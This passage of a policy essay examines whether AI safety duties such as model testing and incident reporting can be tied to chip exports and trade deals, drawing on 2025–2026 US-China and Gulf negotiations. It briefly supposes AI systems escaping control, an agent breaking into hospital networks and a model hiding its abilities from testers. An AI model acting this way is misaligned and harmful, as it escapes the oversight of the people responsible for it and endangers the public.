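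Protecting model weights from theft has some safety value, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Checks on chip diversion would also help in setting up a testing scheme, because anyone who verifies where the chips are and who is using them already has some of the records needed to notice an undeclared training run.

The licences are not public, so they could contain a testing term. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, G42 had joined a voluntary commitment to assess its models for severe risks, and it published a framework for doing so in February 2025. Washington could have made the licences conditional on G42 keeping that commitment, but neither government has said that it did.

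The deals still suggest that Gulf governments will pay a lot for chips, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use chips as a benefit. In the four-party example, state C gains 3 points from access and loses only 1 from the safety duty. The United States asked for investment instead of a safety duty. It could add a testing condition to later shipments, since the campus will need new chips for years, but the Emirates might feel that they were being asked to give more for something they had already bought.

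They also have reason to wonder how long the offer will last. On 20 November 2026, Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), from the broadcaster NPR. If this applied to the Gulf, the American companies that were due to receive most of the Emirates' chips could not build data centres there.

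### A share of the revenue from China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips in China. The government had stopped those sales in April on national security grounds. In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there too, in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

This payment resembles the cash side payments that governments rarely use, except that Nvidia, an American company, pays it to the US government. Chinese buyers contribute only if Nvidia raises its prices. The deal doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an incident, and the payment doesn't depend on how careful the buyer's developers are.

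The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule for the H200 requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips themselves and confirm that they are no more powerful than the rule allows. The buyer must also show that it screens its own customers and will not use the chips for military purposes. Because the chips pass through the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

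John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to the 15% arrangement because it gave the government an incentive to grant licences. A similar incentive would make it harder to enforce a safety duty. Suppose Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s a year to China for $30,000 each, the US government received a quarter of the sales revenue, and the licences depended on Chinese developers testing their models. If one of them hid a model, suspending the licences would cost the government $750 million a year. That is a tiny part of the federal budget, but it would give officials another reason to overlook the breach.

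### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition that aims to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs. VOA (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure, and that it did not intend to isolate any one country.

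The coalition grew quickly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after a summit in June 2026. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best placed of such groupings.

At the June summit, 35 economies also signed a declaration that favors pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This does not necessarily rule out a light testing requirement, but AI companies in those economies could cite the declaration to oppose a demanding one.

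On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement and the declaration's opening, which treats economic security as fundamental to national security.

The signatories agreed to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* explains that members want to keep these from being smuggled, bought by hostile actors or used for economic pressure. They also want to guard infrastructure, including ports, energy systems and communications networks, against disruption, hostile control and data leaks.

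The ten governments also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed so far would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security and resilience of AI. A proposal to add a duty to test models would probably go to the last group, and the group on pro-innovation policy might oppose it.

The text is vague about what members get in return. It recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but that does not guarantee members access to chips. Hindustan Times says the real test will be whether partners' access to chips, minerals and energy changes. An early sign was discouraging. The day after Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced chips there would need a licence.

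The declaration therefore imposes no safety duty and offers no benefit that members would lose by neglecting their other duties. Its membership would be useful if governments later wanted to add both. All five economies that would start Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement belong to the wider coalition, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign in San Francisco. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands as a coalition member. Without TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, the ten signatories could not credibly threaten to cut off anyone's supply.

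China objected even to this loose arrangement. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The official newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). China would presumably react much more strongly to a coalition that refused chips to uncertified countries, and it has the means to do so. According to estimates in Hindustan Times, it mines about 60% and processes 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and makes 94% of permanent magnets.

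### Beijing and Washington

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The Beijing summit in May produced mainly commercial results. The two governments chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and planned to use the Board of Trade to lower tariffs on some of each other's goods.

They announced a figure of $30 billion, but it was unclear at first what it covered. Evenett (2026) noted in *The Missing Deliverable* that it might combine trade in both directions. Zhang (2026) reports in *China, US discuss potential reciprocal tariff reduction* that China's commerce ministry then said each side's list would be worth $30 billion or more, and that the goods might get the ordinary tariff rates that WTO members charge one another, or lower ones. The governments had only agreed in principle to discuss this.

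The American side chose goods on which it could cut tariffs with little sacrifice. Evenett quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, citing fireworks as an example of products the United States does not intend to make at home. Bessent added that Americans would keep importing such goods from China whatever the tariff. If he is right, the tariff cut would save American shoppers money but give Chinese factories few extra sales, so China would not concede much on AI to get it or keep it.

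The United States gained sales of 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion of farm goods in Beijing. Asked what else it had gained, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said, "I get to keep tariffs on China, which is pretty awesome" (Shepardson and Lawder). He expected US tariffs on Chinese goods to stay higher than those on other countries' goods, probably permanently. Washington therefore still has many tariffs it could offer to cut in return for a safety obligation, if it were willing to do so.

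AI safety became a formal part of the results in September, when Xi visited Washington. China's foreign ministry listed eight outcomes. The fifth included the tariff arrangement, the seventh covered the AI dialogue and the channel for AI incidents, and the eighth was the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo. Neither government has said that any outcome depended on another. Based on what is public, China could ignore the incident channel and keep the lower tariffs on toys.

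The tariff cuts were also less settled than the AI talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that China called them an arrangement, while the White House said the two sides had reached consensus on "recommendations". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reproduces much of the White House's account, lists farm goods, wood, cosmetics and medical devices among the American exports. The Chinese exports include small appliances, toys and children's car seats.

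Each government cut its tariffs in exchange for the other's cut. In 2025, $30 billion was roughly a tenth of what the United States imported from China and more than a quarter of what it exported there, so even this swap was not obviously bad for Washington. But it left neither side with a tariff concession to offer in exchange for something on AI.

The governments may have linked the two subjects privately, since the same people handled both. VOA, citing Reuters, says that Bessent discussed the incident mechanism with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads his country's trade talks. Either man could have hinted that progress on one subject would help the other. Such a hint would be negotiation linkage at most, and it would not give either government a right to withhold anything later.

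The summit gave China and the United States more time to negotiate a larger deal. They extended their trade truce by two months from 10 November, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026), a Reuters report.

### Shenzhen

Before the third summit, Bessent described a more specific agenda for AI. In a 10 November speech, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful because, if American testers had found a way to stop a model from hiding its abilities, Chinese testers could use it too without either side revealing a model. But governments can exchange such advice without requiring any developer to test its models.

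The incident channel was not yet working when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Under the officials' plan, it is meant to stop an AI accident or a misunderstanding from growing into a security crisis. VOA reports that the governments relied on direct contact between senior officials in the meantime.

The day after the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he didn't say what they would require or when they would be negotiated. This was a notable change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. He was also inconsistent during the trip. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

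Bessent announced the other result, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Xi's published statement was more general. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already agreed, more narrowly, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation under the new understanding or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Nobody has answered that, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

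Even a precise version would not be one of the safety duties that a package needs, because it restricts how armed forces use AI and does not require anyone to test models or report on them. Neither government said that it had given anything in return.

Accounts of the tariff cuts conflict. At the start of the meeting, Trump told Xi that each side had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, which he called the "30-for-30" deal. "We have split up the tariffs", he said. But according to CNA, Reuters had reported the week before that the deal was not final. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, points out that the first official accounts of the meeting gave no starting date for the cuts. Washington had not yet published its own account. The safest reading is that the two governments had settled the size of the cuts, and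 perhaps the lists of goods, but had not put them into effect.

Progress on this small benefit has been slow. Officials had been discussing the same $30 billion since May, and the Board of Trade did not hold its first meeting, by video, until 13 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, asked how the governments could talk about a broader deal if they could not deliver even this one. Under an AI package, the same two bureaucracies would have to deliver more valuable goods, such as chips.

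### The chip rule and the safety talks

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule limiting how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

China had a lot at stake. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

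The United States could have built a package around that third by offering to let Chinese developers keep renting above the limit if they let an accredited laboratory test their largest models. Neither government has reported any such offer. The United States instead restricted renting, the form of access it could most easily withdraw, while it continued to license H200s, which stay in China once Nvidia delivers them.

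There are sensible reasons for the new curbs. American officials could not see who was using the chips in many foreign data centres, and the rentals had let Chinese companies use chips more advanced than any they could legally buy. But politics may matter more. CNA describes an open dispute in Trump's cabinet, in which Bessent complained that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict chip exports. James Chen, a professor of international relations at Tamkang University in Taipei, thought the curbs had more to do with that dispute than with confronting China.

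The split makes a package harder to negotiate. Bessent leads the talks on AI safety and wants tighter chip controls, so he is unlikely to offer chips in exchange for testing. Lutnick is more willing to sell chips to China, but he does not run the safety talks. Guo thinks talks on AI safety have probably become less likely, partly because Chinese officials can see the infighting and do not know whom to deal with.

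Trump did seem to treat chip limits as part of the wider relationship. CNA cites American press reports that he had put off tougher limits before the trip. On the day the rule came out, he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He also told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. After the summit he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, though he worried that China would then make its own. He did not mention testing as a condition in any of these remarks, so they gave Xi no reason to think better safety practices would get China better chips.

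China connected the rule to trade. Its commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. China had carried out a similar threat before. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. The two governments then shelved both measures under their truce.

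This time China held back. On 24 November, days before a deadline, it extended its pause on curbs on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in products from chips to military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience" but still had many options. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit. Bloomberg found no evidence that the two moves were connected.

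The United States and China already practise issue linkage, with some effect. Each holds back on chips or minerals partly because the other could retaliate. They have not used this leverage to protect AI safety, and at present they could hardly do so. China can tell when Washington publishes a new chip rule, but neither government could show that the other had misused an incident channel or broken AI guardrails, because the channel is not running and the guardrails have not been written.

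American officials could still bring AI testing into the trade talks. In the same week as the chip rule, Trump signed a document in Manila marking the "substantial conclusion" of a trade agreement with Thailand, one of the countries that now need chip licences. Officials were still finishing the details, so they had time to offer easier licences in return for a Thai law requiring AI testing. A small agreement like this would involve less distrust than one with China, and it would show whether American officials would withhold chips over a missed test.

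A bargain with China has a tighter schedule. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, days after a new Congress convenes. The Democrats who will lead it have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls. Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit calls such measures "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If they became law, Trump could no longer offer that equipment in return for testing, and Xi would have a new reason to restrict minerals.

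## Should AI safety talks be kept apart from trade talks?

The United States and China already discuss trade and AI safety in the same meetings. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their September exchanges on AI took place during economic and trade consultations. Those consultations could soon become much harder because the trade truce runs out in January 2027 and Washington announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. China replied that it "reserves the right to take necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If the truce collapses, either government might suspend the AI talks too.

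Some people would therefore keep safety out of commercial bargaining altogether. Others would still offer commercial benefits for it, or threaten to cut trade.

### The case for keeping safety separate

In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, September 2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that AI safety talks should be insulated from the economic contest because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She rejects both a package deal and an agreement based on trust. She thinks each government needs to see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness.

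To illustrate the danger she has in mind, suppose states A and B put tariffs and incident reporting in one agreement, and either can suspend all of it if the other breaks any term. A raises its steel tariffs, and B suspends the agreement. A week later, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escapes from a laboratory in B and shuts down hospitals in A. B's engineers know it was an accident, but their government has told them to stop reporting. A sees only a cyberattack from a country it is in a trade war with. The tariff dispute has stopped the warnings and made A more likely to retaliate.

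China has suspended safety talks over other disputes. It cancelled meetings with the American military on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Neither set of talks was part of a package, so keeping subjects apart on paper does not guarantee that governments will treat them separately. But a package would make suspension easier by giving governments a legal right to suspend talks.

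Another argument for separation is that international safety regimes usually start small. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) says civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps. For AI, the article suggests focusing on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that escape control. It also suggests that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

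Aviation and nuclear safety both support this argument. At the Chicago conference in 1944, governments could not agree on which airlines could fly where, but they still adopted common technical rules and left most commercial rights to deals between pairs of countries. The Soviet Union at first concealed the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, but by September governments had adopted a convention requiring early warning of such accidents, and no government had to offer tariff cuts in exchange.

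Disease surveillance is a weaker example of keeping safety talks separate from commercial ones, since Indonesia withheld its flu samples until other governments negotiated over vaccines. Aviation safety also gained commercial conditions later, when the United States began to limit new flights from countries with poor oversight. A regime can therefore start with separate safety rules and tie them to commercial benefits once governments have a standard to use.

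### Why would the country in second place accept restraint?

A country that is behind in AI has little reason to stop developing it just because the leader is willing to stop too. O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans deal with this by offering access to AI or chips in return for regulation.

The problem became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can catch up. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the essay combined pacing with measures to keep the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effects on competition as well as on safety.

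Whether China would need payment depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose A and B consider slowing their largest training runs together. B thinks that staying in second place would cost it 6 points and that an AI disaster would cost it 100. If it believes that slowing down would cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, it values the agreement at

0.10 × 100 − 6 = +4

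and would sign without being paid. If it believes the reduction would be only 2 percentage points, the value is

0.02 × 100 − 6 = −4

and it would need a benefit worth more than 4 points.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A government that agreed would be closer to the first case. The paper adds that the United States could keep a general technological lead without racing to build superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Even in the first case, B might do better still by secretly continuing while A slowed down, so each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down too.

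An accident could also change B's estimate. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, expects an AI incident that kills people to push Trump and Xi into direct talks. In an interview Shapira published as *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also says nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. If he is right, governments should develop ways to verify compliance before any such accident, whether or not they can agree now on what to offer in exchange for restraint.

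The United States might not need China's consent to slow its AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies held new models back for an extra six months. The article therefore argues that the United States could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead.

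This weakens the case both for rewarding China and for threatening it. But holding back a finished model does not stop its developer from training a more powerful one, as the article acknowledges. Limiting American developers' computing power would slow them directly, but it would also shrink their lead. If the worry is that someone will build a dangerous system, a slower China could still build one later.

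### Threatening to throttle trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose using trade as a threat. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down.

If B values restraint at −4, a believable threat to cut trade worth more than 4 points to B would be enough to make it sign. A trade threat has an advantage over an offer of chips because it gives B's developers nothing they could use to build a dangerous model. A also loses little if B gives in. If B refuses, A has to give up some trade itself, and B can retaliate, as China did with rare earths in 2025.

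A government that imposes a tariff for other reasons can no longer use the threat of that tariff to bargain over AI. If Washington imposes its planned 20% tariff over manufacturing capacity whatever China does about AI, China cannot avoid it by slowing its AI developers. Washington would then have to threaten something further or offer to remove the tariff in exchange for restraint.

The threat would also have to last as long as the duty, because B would still prefer not to comply. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the Chinese government has little willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments. If that is true, a signature obtained under pressure would be worth little without inspections.

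*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers their survival. They could secretly degrade a training run or physically damage a data centre. This threat does not depend on trade, so a tariff dispute would not remove it. But governments that expected sabotage would find it harder to tell an accident from an attack, and would need a working emergency channel even more.

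### Which safety duties need no payment?

The United States and China can both benefit from notifying each other of AI emergencies, even if the agreement offers no commercial benefits. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that one trigger for notification could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would want to know how to stop it, and Washington would want Beijing to know that it was not an attack.

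Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), says that a US-China alert channel for AI safety requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but does not require them to trust each other first. He recommends named contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures to help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

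Reporting still hurts a country by exposing its mistakes. Suppose that with each report the sender loses 1 point and the receiver gains 5. If A has three accidents a year and B has one, A loses 3 points and gains 5, while B loses 1 and gains 15, so both should keep reporting. If A had six accidents for each of B's, it would lose 6 points to gain 5 and might stop. This imbalance matters because most of the incidents named in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) involved American models. But the example leaves out the sender's gain from preventing mistaken retaliation, which could far outweigh the embarrassment.

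Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. A government will hesitate to report an escaped model if the other side might cite the report to justify new export controls. The agreement could forbid using reports this way. Both countries would also need laws requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments, so that officials know about them and can warn the other side.

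The duties in this table differ in how well they pass the two tests.

| Duty | Does it help both sides without payment? | Could it survive a trade war? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency notification | Usually, if reports stay confidential | Yes, if both governments keep answering |
| Exchanging advice on how to test models | Often, though it may reveal secrets | Possibly, but officials may stop meeting |
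| Admitting outside testers before release | Only if the government already wants the tests | More easily if domestic law requires it |
| Limiting development | Only if each fears the race more than the cost of slowing | Not if its consent depends on trade benefits or threats |

India and Pakistan show that an exchange of information that requires little of either side can survive very bad relations. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every 1 January since 1992. They continued after their 1999 conflict in Kargil, after they cut most trade in 2019 and after the fighting of May 2025. By contrast, in April 2025 India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides valuable river water between the two countries. However, an annual list is easier to deliver than an urgent warning, so the example does not prove that an AI channel would work in a crisis.

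China and the United States have a poor record with urgent calls. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that a notification channel is easily achievable but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements in mid-November 2026 still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

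A dispute over chips also mildly tested the AI talks in November. After Washington restricted rentals of advanced chips, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the disagreement might affect the coming AI safety dialogue. The leaders met in Shenzhen anyway, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China had not yet carried out its threat to retaliate, so a collapse of the trade truce would be a much harder test.

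### Could governments hold back safety in order to sell it?

If governments can get commercial benefits in return for safety measures, they have a reason to delay measures they would otherwise take in their own interest. Suppose an incident-reporting law would be worth 1 point a year to country B even without a deal. B thinks a year's delay would give it a 50% chance of getting chips worth 3 points in return for passing the law. It gives up 1 point for an expected 1.5, so it waits, and neither country gets the reports that year.

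China and the United States may be tempted to withhold safety cooperation to win trade concessions because they want different things. *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, says that Washington's requests before the September summit were mostly defensive, such as help against AI-directed cyberattacks, while Beijing wanted looser chip controls. Beijing could withhold that help until it gets the chips, even against attacks that also threaten China.

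A UN carbon-credit scheme paid factories, mainly in China and India, to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. Lambert Schneider's 2011 evaluation found signs that some factories produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

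Supporters of linkage can reply that governments should reward only burdensome duties. Governments could require every party to meet baseline duties, such as emergency notification, without compensation, and offer chips only to parties that accept outside testing or limits on development. A government could still exaggerate the burden of testing or limits, but it would have less reason to withhold a warning.

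### China's fear of containment

Chinese commentators have warned that the United States could use AI safety to hold China back. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gave this warning about the AI talks. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". In July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

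These are public statements in state-linked media, so they may be partly a bargaining position. But the fear has some basis, since Amodei calls for both tighter chip controls and pacing in his essay. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls mentioning American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

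A threat to restrict trade would probably strengthen China's fear of containment. An offer of chips could weaken that fear, because a country trying to contain China would not normally sell it more computing power. Separate safety talks could also help, but only if the United States did not use what it learned there to write new restrictions.

China also uses safety to justify trade controls. In October 2026 it proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, and its commerce ministry said one aim was "ensuring that AI remains under human control". KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* notes that the proposal could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters. The two governments would therefore struggle to keep every safety question out of trade talks, even if both wanted to.

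### Would separate texts help?

Governments could link some AI safety duties to trade and keep others apart from it by putting them in separate texts with different suspension rules. The text on emergency notification would not mention commercial benefits, and no government could suspend it over tariffs, chips or anything else. A government would have to give a year's notice to leave, as under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

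A second agreement could exchange access to chips for outside testing. A missed test would justify withholding some chip licences, but not stopping emergency warnings. Limits on AI development would need a third agreement that let each country resume development if the other broke the limits, since neither would agree to slow down alone indefinitely.

This arrangement would give up some enforcement power. If B concealed an accident, the texts would not allow A to withhold chips in response. A might accept this for emergency warnings, because B often has its own reasons to send them, but the arrangement would work poorly for outside testing if B did not want to test.

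An angry government could also refuse to answer the phone even if the texts are separate. The governments could make this less likely by giving the channel to technical staff, as Triolo suggests, instead of the officials who negotiate tariffs. They could also require a short daily test message. If B stopped replying during a trade dispute, A would know before an accident that it could not rely on the channel.
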